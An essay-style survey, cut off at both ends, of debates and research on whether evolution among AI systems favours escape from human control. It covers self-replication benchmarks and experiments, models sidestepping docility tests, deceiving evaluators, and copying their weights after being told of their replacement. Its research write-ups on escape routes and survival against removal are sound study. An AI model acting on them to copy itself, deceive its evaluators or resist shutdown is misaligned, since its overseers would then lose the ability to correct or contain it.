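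These limits depend on how much heat the machines release. If they released a thousandth as much, the final doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling the environment's water. Freitas knew of no design that efficient and doubted that early ones would do much better than natural enzymes. Even within the limits, a process that takes 20 months can still run to completion if nobody stops it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 book by Freitas and Ralph Merkle, argues that effective countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. The time gained from the heat limits would therefore help most if people had done much of that work beforehand.

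## Would selection among AI systems favour those that escape control?

A simple computer worm makes identical copies, so it never gets better at evading the people trying to stop it. AI systems change from one version to the next, and people copy some versions far more than others. This process could favour systems that escape control, if escaping helped them spread. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether it would, and much of the disagreement is about who decides which systems to copy.

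### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety started the debate with *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argues that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, and that selection tends to produce selfish behaviour.

AI systems vary because many companies build them and users adapt them. In one of Hendrycks's examples, a company instructs its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous company tells its agent not to get caught. New systems also inherit much from old ones, since developers build on what worked and companies with weaker designs copy stronger ones. Competition then determines which designs spread. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than a rival that checks only a few, so over time companies drop the checks and hand over more decisions to their AI systems.

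Hendrycks expects selfish agents, which pursue their own interests with little regard for people, to win this competition. An agent willing to break the law has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones. It may seldom use those, but it will do better whenever it can profit from a crime that nobody notices. Deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown would help for similar reasons. Animals evolve to help each other, mostly when they are related or can return the favour, but he doubts that the same process would protect people from much more capable AI systems. Careful developers could not solve the problem alone by building altruistic systems, because less altruistic ones would outcompete those systems.

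He thinks this could happen quickly, because AI systems that redesign themselves might go through several generations in minutes. He calls his scenario speculative and proposes ways to prevent it, such as designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do, and building institutions that encourage cooperation.

Whether competition favours selfish agents depends partly on how often people catch them. Suppose agents that are willing to break the law start with 1 per cent of a market, and their share relative to their rivals' grows by 5 per cent each time customers renew their contracts. They will have half the market after about 94 renewals, or nearly eight years if customers renew monthly. But if customers or regulators catch and withdraw more than about 5 per cent of these agents between renewals, their share will shrink.

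### Domestication

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, reply that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum. A population can meet all three and still evolve very differently from wild animals. They use Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Most computer viruses, for instance, are a marginal case because they copy themselves without mutating.

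AI development is far from the typical Darwinian case too. Engineers make many changes on purpose and can partly predict the effects. They sometimes redesign a system from scratch, whereas evolution mostly takes small steps. Developers also borrow ideas from their rivals, so a new system may inherit features from many sources. A useful trick can spread even if the system that first had it disappears.

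Boudry and Friederich compare this process to domestication. The wolves from which dogs descend competed to reproduce, but people increasingly decided which animals would breed. In an experiment that Dmitry Belyaev began in the Soviet Union in 1959, researchers bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and after about 35 generations most of the foxes sought out human company. Boudry thinks that companies, regulators and customers now select AI systems in much the same way, and that the resulting systems are obedient to the point of being annoying.

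The argument assumes that humans supervise how AI systems reproduce. Boudry and Friederich call reproduction without that supervision "going feral", and they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave if very capable systems did this. Selection would then favour whatever kept a system running and copying itself, including resistance to being switched off. A commenter on Boudry's essay points out that this might take a while, because feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into their ancestors.

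Domestication is reassuring only if the breeders want docile systems and can recognise them. Belyaev's foxes could not work out that the researchers were selecting for tameness and fake it, but an AI system might pass a test of docility because it has recognised the test rather than because it is docile. Some breeders also want traits other than docility, and even a docile system does little to reassure other people if the owner it obeys is a criminal.

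### Does a wish to dominate come with intelligence?

In 2019 the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that AI had no reason to develop a human-like drive for dominance, because it would not be a product of natural selection. Steven Pinker similarly argues that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that having more of it doesn't supply any particular end. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* traces drives like dominance to living things' need to keep feeding and repairing themselves to survive, a need language models don't have. Boudry gives the example of chess programs, which developers have been strengthening for decades and which now beat every grandmaster, but are no harder to control than before.

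If intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate, a system might also have the drive without much intelligence. Chess programs show only that intelligence can exist without the drive, but viruses and weeds spread persistently with no intelligence at all. *Robot Evolution*, a 2021 paper, argues that physical robots able to evolve could do significant harm with only the intelligence of an animal, especially if they cooperated in large numbers as ants do.

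LeCun and Pinker therefore give good reason to doubt that intelligence alone will make a system want power. But their argument doesn't make a simple system less worrying if selection has already equipped it to spread. It also leaves open whether a system with some other long-range goal would seek power as a means to that goal.

### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry discuss the case of the simple system in *Evolvable AI*, published in PNAS on 20 April 2026. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control which systems reproduce. In an ecosystem scenario, which systems reproduce depends on their success in an open environment.

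Both already exist in a limited form. Engineers have used genetic algorithms to evolve solutions since the 1960s, and they now use similar cycles of variation and selection to improve AI models and the instructions they run on. Tierra, Tom Ray's world of self-copying programs, was a small ecosystem, although Ray kept it confined.

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a system in which coding agents improve themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. Müller and his colleagues think such methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, but Boudry considers this one ordinary breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. He is right about the present system, but the same method would work with a different test, and it doesn't require a person to choose the test carefully.

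Müller and his colleagues also doubt that breeders would stay in charge. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control. But developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, and in a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and his colleagues describe this as "closing the very gap that enables human control". According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect this to make AI systems both more able and more likely to deceive people and escape.

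Boudry offers chess programs as an answer to this, but chess is a poor test because a program can get stronger at it without learning anything about the people who run it or the computer it runs on. Developers of AI agents select for skill at writing software and operating computers, and an agent would need much the same skills to copy itself without permission. Selecting for ability therefore probably does make escape easier. But it doesn't by itself make a system tend to escape, so the "more likely" half of the claim has little support unless escaping, or something close to it, is also rewarded.

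### Why the risk could come before human-level AI

Müller and his colleagues think the point at which AI can evolve greater complexity unaided may matter more than the point at which it matches human intelligence. A system past that point could start out simple. It would use electricity and computing power that people also need, and they argue that an efficient replicator would sooner or later divert resources vital to human survival. That conclusion is too strong, because replicators often run into limits or opponents first, and a system that depended on data centres would depend on the people who keep them running. But the argument would still apply to any replicator that people failed to hold back, whether or not it was intelligent.

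AI systems might also evolve faster than organisms. They could pass on what they had learned, whereas animals mostly cannot pass on acquired traits through their genes. Bacteria can pick up genes from other bacteria without waiting for the right mutation, and Stuff reports a suggestion that AI could do something similar. A language model could predict which functions it needed to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them.

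Boudry and Friederich cite the same features, borrowing and deliberate redesign, as reasons to think that natural selection would have less influence on AI. The two positions are compatible, because systems that improve by design may still improve quickly even if biology is a worse guide to what they will be like. A population of such systems would also have some foresight. Its members would choose changes by predicting their effects, as an engineer does, while selection determined which changes spread. The population could then cross the valleys of lower fitness that often stop blind evolution.

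### Who counts as a breeder?

The PNAS paper objects that domestication depends on central control, which AI lacks, and argues that the selection of AI systems looks more like ecology than farming. Some developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can copy and modify the model. Even if the original developer selects for docility, social media platforms may select for whatever holds people's attention, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

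Boudry answers that domestication was never centralised either. Thousands of people with different preferences bred dogs and medieval crops, which produced a great variety of breeds. Having many selectors with different tastes should likewise make it less likely that all AI systems end up selfish. Criminals who breed an AI system for crime may do a lot of harm, but the harm serves human aims. He thinks human aims also explain sugar beet and cannabis, which the other side says evolved to exploit human tastes. He compares that claim to saying that poodles manipulate people by being fluffy.

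Boudry is right that different remedies suit the two cases, since a law can deter people who breed harmful systems but can't deter a replicator. However, the line between the cases is less clear than he suggests. If a platform automatically promotes the AI characters that keep users talking longest, and other software automatically makes new versions of the popular ones, people have set up the process but don't choose which characters spread. A character that discouraged users from leaving would spread even if everyone at the company disliked it.

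### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry had set out his criticisms in Quillette on 19 May, and PNAS later published a shorter version. In their reply of 2 July, Müller and colleagues argue that even careful breeders could fail, because they can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour. Such testing can miss rare but catastrophic failures.

If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it fails no more than about three times in 10,000 uses. At that rate, it could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. The estimate also assumes that the tests resemble real use, so it doesn't apply to a system that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

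In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that developers may not understand what happens inside their systems, but says the same was true of all breeders until recently. People bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a vicious dog can bite only the people near it, whereas millions of copies of an AI model may share the same flaw.

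The reply also warns that deceptive AI systems could gain leverage over people. Boudry objects that deception, in the biological sense, must benefit the deceiver. A moth with misleading wing markings doesn't intend anything, but its genes spread because the markings work. A language model's future doesn't depend on whether it fools a user, so he thinks it only appears to deceive, much as it might profess love in a romance. He cites Eric Drexler, who imagined grey goo in 1986 and now argues that AI development selects among parameters and training procedures, not among whole systems struggling to survive.

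This is a fair description of a model that has finished training. But if misleading the grader raises the score during training, the habit will grow stronger, whether or not the model develops interests in the biological sense. Boudry says that companies retrain models that deceive, which discourages deception. But they can retrain only when they notice the deception, so this pressure acts most strongly on deception that is easy to detect.

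A letter that PNAS published on 10 July was more practical. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators could not enforce it as it stands. They propose checking a system and everything connected to it for five things:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without a person.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
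- Something changes them, such as retraining or self-modification.
- Rewards, popularity, profit or survival favour some versions over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a web browser or rented computers.

A system with all five could evolve. Rana and Singh would make developers of powerful agents record each version's ancestry. They would also forbid agents to acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and require tests of whether each system can be shut down. They ask for measurable thresholds but propose few numbers, so regulators would still have to decide how much persistence or variation is too much. Their approach is useful because it replaces an argument about whether AI is "really" Darwinian with questions that an inspector could answer.

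### What happens when AI systems design their successors

Three formal models published in 2026 make different assumptions about who controls copying. Their results are only as reliable as those assumptions, and none of the models estimates how likely AI is to escape control.

Harris models AI systems that design their own successors. People decide how much computing power each one receives, which determines how many descendants it has, but they don't control what the descendants are like. Every new program in the model is a one-way step along a branching tree of possible designs, whereas in biology a later mutation can often undo an earlier one.

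Fitness can fall to zero in this model if each program designs one successor that is slightly worse than itself. But Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest reachable value if that value is finite and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. The locked copies keep good designs from being lost.

He then supposes that people reward apparent usefulness, so that

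fitness = capability + success at deceiving evaluators

Human control over copying does not guarantee honest AI systems. Suppose honest and deceptive systems are equally capable, but in each generation human evaluators give every honest system enough computing power for 10 descendants and every deceptive one enough for 12. If descendants inherit these traits, deceptive systems will outnumber honest ones by about six to one after ten generations, starting from one of each, even though people controlled the copying throughout.

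Harris suggests rewarding performance on objective tasks instead of using human judgement. AI systems might still cheat on the tasks, but nothing would specifically reward fooling people. His model also assumes that deception is never penalised and that AI systems don't communicate, merge their code or respond to what people do. If evaluators caught deceptive systems often enough and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception, as Boudry expects.

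### When selection favours helping people

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's idea that machines would be kind to people because they needed human keepers, and finds that need alone is not enough.

In their model, a lineage consists of AI copies that share a design and infrastructure. Each copy either spends a fraction c of its resources on helping people or spends everything on replication. In each generation there is a probability p that a common failure, such as a fault in the shared software, strikes the whole lineage. People then restore helpful copies with probability s and selfish ones with probability 1 − s. The lineage can also restore itself to some extent, and h is its own capacity to do so divided by the human capacity. If people offer no other rewards, and s is above one half, selection favours lineages in which the share of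 copies that help people is

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

with negative results counting as zero and results above one counting as one. Helping works like an insurance premium. It slows growth in ordinary times but saves the lineage when disaster strikes, so it is worth more when disasters are common and the premium is low. It is worth less when selfish copies also receive help or the lineage can manage alone.

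With a 5 per cent chance of failure and a 10 per cent cost of helping, the formula gives these shares of helpful copies:

| How accurately people target their help (s) | No self-restoration (h = 0) | Some (h = 0.2) | Half the human capacity (h = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 95% | 45% | 24% | 0 |
| 80% | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selection can therefore favour helpful AI without anyone designing it to be helpful, but only if people reward the right systems and those systems remain dependent. If people also reward helpful copies in ordinary times, and the extra reward makes up for what those copies lose by helping, selection favours lineages in which every copy helps.

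Lo and Zhao think neither condition is secure. As AI copies multiply, a fixed amount of human help is split among more of them, so each relies on it less. If investing in self-restoration becomes productive enough, selection abruptly switches from favouring helpfulness to favouring self-reliance. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Penalties can restore the incentive, but if they are too severe and the checks are imperfect, AI lineages do better by appearing helpful or evading the checks. Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to prevent human decline. In this model, however, AI that cannot restore itself cannot drive the human population to zero, because its own numbers fall when people can no longer rescue it.

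Some of these results follow directly from the model's assumptions. The model assumes, without specifying a mechanism, that selfish AI activity reduces human population growth. It also treats careful checking as an inherited trait, so the habit can spread or die out only over human generations, each of which spans 25 to 120 AI generations. Laws and companies can change much faster. The finding about dependence is more robust because it requires only a common failure and a choice about whom to rescue.

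### Safe agents in an unsafe population

Cadotte (2026) argues in *Evolutionary AI Control* that a population of agents can break a safety limit even when every agent passes its individual safety tests.

Keeping the reproduction number below one, the usual rule for containing an outbreak, is not enough if new cases keep arriving from outside in ever larger numbers. Suppose monitoring removes unauthorised copies so quickly that each leaves only half a successor on average. On their own, these copies would die out. But if there are also 1,000 authorised agents whose number doubles every generation, and one in a thousand produces an unauthorised copy each generation, there will be about 680 unauthorised copies after ten generations, and the number will keep growing.

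Interactions between lineages can also cause unwanted growth. Two lineages might each halve every generation on their own, but if each member of either one also makes possible 0.8 new members of the other, equal populations of the two will grow by 30 per cent a generation.

Safety rules that work alone can fail when operators alternate between them. For example, agents might run in two data centres, East and West. Under one rule, each agent in East is replaced by two in West, while agents in West shut down without successors. A second rule does the reverse. Either rule, kept in force, empties both centres within two generations. But if all the agents start in East and the operators switch rules each generation, beginning with the first, the population doubles each generation.

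Selection is the case closest to Hendrycks's argument. Suppose 90 per cent of agents make an unauthorised copy 0.1 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent do so 2 per cent of the time. The average is 0.29 per cent, below a limit of 1 per cent. If the riskier agents reproduce 10 per cent faster, the average will exceed the limit after about 22 generations, even though no agent has changed its behaviour.

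Cadotte also proves conditions under which a population stays safe. Roughly, developers have to limit how fast authorised agents multiply, how often copies escape, and how much harm each escape can do. The expected total harm is then guaranteed to stay within a limit, even if the rules for copying change. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who deliberately releases agents outside the system, and agents that reproduce by the rules may still harm people in other ways.

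### Facts and acceptable risk

Who controls copying is a factual question, and the sides disagree about it less than their language suggests. According to Boudry, Hendrycks comes close to claiming that AI already evolves without control, while Müller and his colleagues say only that it is getting dangerously near that point. The ancestry records that Rana and Singh want would help to settle the question, because they would show how often agents start other agents without approval and which changes their successors keep.

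Whether breeding for ability weakens control is also a factual question. Boudry cites evidence that newer models score better on tests of alignment, or how well their behaviour matches what people want. Scores should rise if domestication works, but also if developers are selecting systems that are good at satisfying evaluators, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two. Tests that the systems can't recognise as tests, or inspection of their internal workings, would be better evidence.

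Hendrycks's claim is the least secure of those in dispute. Market competition can reward selfish systems, but customers, courts and regulators can penalise selfishness, and he doesn't show that they will fail to do so. Boudry is also too confident in domestication, since Harris's model shows how human breeders could select for deception without wanting it. Nobody in the debate disputes that unsupervised reproduction would be dangerous.

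The dispute over the precautionary principle is about how much risk is acceptable, so better evidence would not end it. Boudry accepts extra caution where the harm would be truly catastrophic and irreversible. But he and his opponents could agree on the probability of disaster and still disagree about how much to give up to avoid it.

A ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which both sides support, would have few drawbacks because few useful products need to spread by themselves. Central control of all AI reproduction, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says must be "absolute and complete", would have much greater drawbacks. Taken literally, this requirement would end the free publication of model weights, since nobody can control who copies a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

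## How close are AI systems to reproducing and evolving on their own?

The urgency of a ban on releasing self-replicating agents depends on what AI systems can already do. To reproduce and evolve on their own, they would have to copy themselves, obtain computing power and money, survive attempts to remove them, pass on their differences to their copies, and undergo selection by something other than people. By late 2026 researchers had demonstrated several of these abilities, mostly in tests that were easier than real conditions.

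### Copying

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a set of tests called RepliBench to track the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They did best at the early stages, such as buying computing power, and struggled to install a copy on another machine and keep it running there.

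RepliBench tests each skill separately, but a real attempt would require all of them in sequence. If copying took four steps and an agent succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time. But with ten tries, it would have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

Later experiments tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research told agents to copy an AI model onto machines that the team had set up to be vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 6 per cent for a version released nine months earlier. Claude was installing another company's model rather than itself, but a small model with public weights did copy itself in 33 per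 cent of runs.

These experiments measure models' ability, not their inclination. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, no model AISI tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. But inclination may depend on the situation. Air and colleagues cite an earlier study in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after researchers told them that a new model would replace them.

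*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports the newest result, which concerns self-replication on cheaper hardware. In tests at Anthropic, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process. Anthropic had removed some security steps from these tests, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026). Models small enough for household devices, such as television boxes, could already do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

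### Computing power and money

If an AI system rents machines at $2 an hour per copy, it has to pay about $1,400 a month to run one copy and $1.4 million to run a thousand. RepliBench shows that agents can complete simplified versions of the steps needed to start renting, including passing a bank's identity checks. But renting a machine once is much easier than earning enough to keep it for a year, especially if banks and cloud companies are trying to detect customers who aren't human.

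A system that takes over other people's machines does not have to pay for them, but most computers cannot run a large model. Small models would run on more of them. In Zhou and Freeman's tests, a small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Household devices are slow but numerous, and their owners pay for the electricity.

### Surviving removal

The evidence is weakest on whether copies could last. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small deployments without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust. METR expected robustness to increase substantially within months.

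A population spread over household devices would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off. It might also grow slowly. Zhou and Freeman estimate that it would take days to double. If copies double every three days when nobody interferes, the population will shrink if defenders remove each copy after about four days on average. For the Slammer worm, they would have had about 12 seconds. A company that monitors its servers has plenty of time to find and remove a copy in four days, but the owner of a smart oven may not notice one for years.

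### Passing on differences

Offspring can inherit changes without inheriting a new model. The software around an agent's model supplies its tools, instructions and way of working. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) evolved that software while the model stayed fixed. Their system starts with one coding agent in an archive and repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from the archive. A high test score makes an agent more likely to become a parent, and having many offspring already makes it less likely.
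2. The parent examines its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
3. The new agent takes a programming test.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive. Otherwise the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real programming jobs, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. It had inherited better editing tools and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing the best. The improvements also worked with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the system had not used during evolution. With that model, the first agent solved 19 per cent of problems and the evolved agent solved 59.5 per cent.

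Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored worse than their parents, but they stayed in the archive, and later changes built on them. When the researchers kept only the latest working version instead of an archive, one poor change made later improvements harder.

As Boudry noted, people still set the fitness test. Zhang and colleagues used programming tests, assuming that an agent that writes better code will also be better at rewriting itself. The agents could not change the test or the rule for picking parents. They also ran in isolation, on computing power that the researchers supplied, so an agent could reproduce only if it was picked as a parent. The researchers found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that if a test leaves out safety, repeated selection could make agents less safe from one generation to the next.

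Newer systems leave less of the process fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes agents that can also rewrite the procedure that improves them, although the system still tests the results. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, considers how productive all of an agent's descendants are. That would let a mediocre agent keep reproducing if its offspring were promising, which blind selection would not do.

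### Learned changes that pass between agents

Agents can also change while people are using them, if they keep a record of past events. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, first trained a small model to use a coding tool on mathematics problems. The model lost 0.7 points for using the tool and 0.2 for reasoning without it, and gained 1.2 points for a correct answer on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. The tool was therefore worth using only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or about 42 on an easy one.

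The agent worked through rounds of easy problems with its past results in view, and the researchers then tested it on hard ones. After five rounds, one version with extra training had cut its tool use on hard problems from 57 to 17 per cent, and its accuracy had fallen from 59 to 45 per cent. Without the extra training, the model's accuracy fell only from 55 to 50 per cent, so the trained version had lost its initial advantage.

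In a second experiment, eight agents decided over three rounds whether to collude. Each colluder's money grew by 20 per cent if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20 per cent if too few did, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. Every agent could see the others' choices and the results. When success needed only two or four colluders, collusion spread, even among agents trained to avoid it. In one run that needed four, the number of colluders rose from five in the first round to seven in the second and all eight in the third. When success needed six or eight, early failures reduced collusion, often almost to zero.

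Han and colleagues interpret both results as a loss of alignment, but the first looks more like ordinary learning applied too widely, since an agent that has seen only easy problems has some reason to stop paying for a tool. No agent reproduced. The changes came from the record in each agent's instructions, not from its weights, so deleting the record should undo them. The changes would become heritable if operators gave these records to new agents, as a company might to avoid training each one from scratch.

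### Selection by something other than people

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, by Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), combines inheritance with selection that happens without a person deciding each case. In each run, 20 agents answered difficult multiplication problems for 25 rounds. All used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that shape how a model behaves. Each agent started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong.

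In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token, or word fragment, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was rewritten from that of one of the five most profitable agents. In a neutral version without money, the software replaced two agents at random each round. The researchers ran each version ten times.

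| Version | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging agents for tokens ruined their accuracy, even though nothing in that market rewarded wrong answers. The model gets such sums right mainly by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. A typical agent in the first round lost about 209 units and would have been bankrupt by the fifth. Prompts telling the model to be silent, such as one that began "You are a silent calculator", spread because they kept agents solvent for longer. In eight of the ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder.

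No agent planned any of this. The agents had no information about the payment rules or the possibility of bankruptcy, received no feedback, and kept no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the market either. Accuracy rose in the neutral version, though not by a statistically significant amount, which helps to rule out rewriting alone as the cause of the collapse.

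The experiment is good evidence that selection can spread a harmful trait that nobody rewarded. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems are escaping human selection, because the researchers wrote the payment rules and their software did all the copying. Real customers would stop paying for a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best to services whose customers notice the price of an answer but cannot easily check whether it is right. The researchers used only one model and one kind of task, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

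Spore.fun is an attempt at something similar in a real market. According to Phala, the company that hosts it, AI agents issue cryptocurrency tokens and can reproduce once they reach a valuation of $500,000. Offspring inherit their parents' traits with mutations, and failed agents delete themselves. This is closer to the ecosystem scenario than any laboratory test, because nobody running the project decides which agents succeed. But people wrote the rules, and an agent's survival depends largely on whether speculators want its token. The rules also aren't evidence that later generations got better at surviving.

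### Prompts and personas that spread

A complete model is a large file that needs powerful hardware, but the text that gives an agent its personality and instructions may fill only a few pages. *Personality Self-Replicators* argues that such a persona could copy itself without copying the model's weights. The new copy could run on a company's commercial model, so the agent would not have to steal or install one. The company could cut off the copy by closing its account, if it could tell that account from millions of ordinary ones.

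Text of this kind has already spread in a laboratory. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which a malicious prompt passed itself from one AI application to another. The cases outside laboratories are harder to interpret. In 2025 the writer Adele Lopez described chatbot users whose chatbots had taken on similar mystical personas. Some users posted text that others could paste into their own chatbots to bring out the same persona. In a 2026 case, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's shared answers to their tasks on a public wiki. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, counted about 18,000 of these agents' posts, but the count doesn't show how many agents acted on what they read.

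Lopez's cases are anecdotes, and the number of wiki posts doesn't show whether the text spread from one user or agent to another. To measure spread, researchers would have to trace who took up a text from whom and calculate its reproduction number, the average number of new adopters that each adopter produces. Suppose each user who adopts a persona posts it where 1,000 others see it. If one reader in 2,000 adopts and reposts it, the reproduction number is 0.5 and the persona will die out. If one in 500 does, the number is 2 and it will spread. Either rate could produce thousands of posts, especially if many users or agents arrived at similar text independently.

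Personas could also evolve, much as the silent prompts did in the simulated market, because users who edit the text before posting it would supply the variation.

### Which requirements are met

| Requirement | State by late 2026 | What the evidence lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Met in simplified tests | Reliable success against well-defended machines |
| Passing on differences | Met in systems that people run | Inherited changes to the model itself |
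| Computing power and money | Partly met | An income that lasts |
| Selection by something other than people | Partly met | An environment whose rules people didn't write |
| Surviving removal | Not met | Copies that withstand a determined search |

An AI lineage would need all five at once to evolve in the open, and the experiments on copying used different systems from the experiments on inheritance and selection. Copying is improving fastest, so the first two rows are little evidence of how long the last will hold. Personas can evolve more easily because users supply the computing power and no central authority chooses which texts spread. But they still depend on the models that run them, and a company that changes its model may wipe out a persona it never noticed.

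## Does loss of human control require an AI that plans far ahead?

Most writers on loss of human control fear a capable system that works out how power would serve its aims and then sets out to gain it. Such a system needs foresight, but people might also lose control to AI systems that evolved in the open or look only a little way ahead, or through institutions that gradually hand their work to AI.

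### Why planning might be necessary

Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts power-seeking AI with a nuclear accident. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to outwit the people containing it. Carlsmith grants that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer to power-seeking AI, though they too lack the intelligence to work against their opponents. If an AI system doesn't seek power, he finds it hard to see why people would fail to notice and correct the harm before it threatened humanity. Amphibian declines from the chytrid fungus peaked before anyone knew the cause, which is a reason for caution about this argument.

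He therefore concentrates on systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to reach its objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is good enough to show what would follow from gaining or losing power over people. It could predict what would happen if it resisted being switched off about as well as a person could.

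AlphaGo, the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, plans ahead but has no strategic awareness, because it models only the board.

Power helps with almost any objective, and being switched off prevents a system from achieving it, so systems with very different objectives would have a reason to seek power and avoid being switched off. This is called instrumental convergence. If a system has objectives its designers didn't intend, and plans well enough to notice the value of power, Carlsmith expects it by default to seek power they didn't mean it to have. He gives a small example in which OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide and seek, rewarding hiders for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them. The agents learned to control movable blocks and ramps, though they weren't directly rewarded for this.

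AI systems with bad objectives don't always seek power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and, in certain storms, supplies one town and leaves another dark. This could do a lot of harm, but operators can fix the system if it doesn't acquire extra computers or stop them from overriding it. He also accepts that training might produce a planner that never considers seizing power, though he suspects this would be difficult to get right.

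Most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, but Carlsmith argues that this depends on how hard power is to get. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system much more capable than its overseers might find power similarly easy to get.

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, raises a different objection. She argues that a system can tend toward an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. An ordinary thermostat keeps a room warm, but one that took every opportunity to do so would upgrade the house, pay for research and build a mining empire to fund it. Many possible systems lie between these two. An AI system might plan shrewdly to make a supermarket chain profitable without ever considering manipulating everyone's brains, because it didn't learn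 that kind of behaviour. Grace thinks customers may prefer such systems, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace's objection weakens the step from having a goal to seeking power, but it doesn't remove the danger, because she accepts that customers also have reasons to want systems that pursue goals more thoroughly. If such a system has the properties Carlsmith describes, how far ahead it plans will strongly affect whether power is worth seeking.

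### How the planning horizon changes the sums

Carlsmith regards an AI that plans for long-term objectives as the clearest case of danger. Such an AI has time to gain power and use it. Its long horizon can also justify temporary sacrifices, such as behaving well until people trust it enough to deploy it.

Suppose an AI system could seize resources that would bring it an extra b per step, starting 20 steps from now and continuing forever. If it discounts each further step by the factor γ, that income is worth this much to it now:

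γ²⁰ · b / (1 − γ)

Suppose the system normally receives a reward of 1 per step and would also have to give this up for the first 20 steps to seize the resources. The attempt is then worthwhile only if b is greater than 1/γ²⁰ − 1.

| γ | Present value of the seized income | Present value of the earnings given up | How large b must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82b | 18 | 0.22 |
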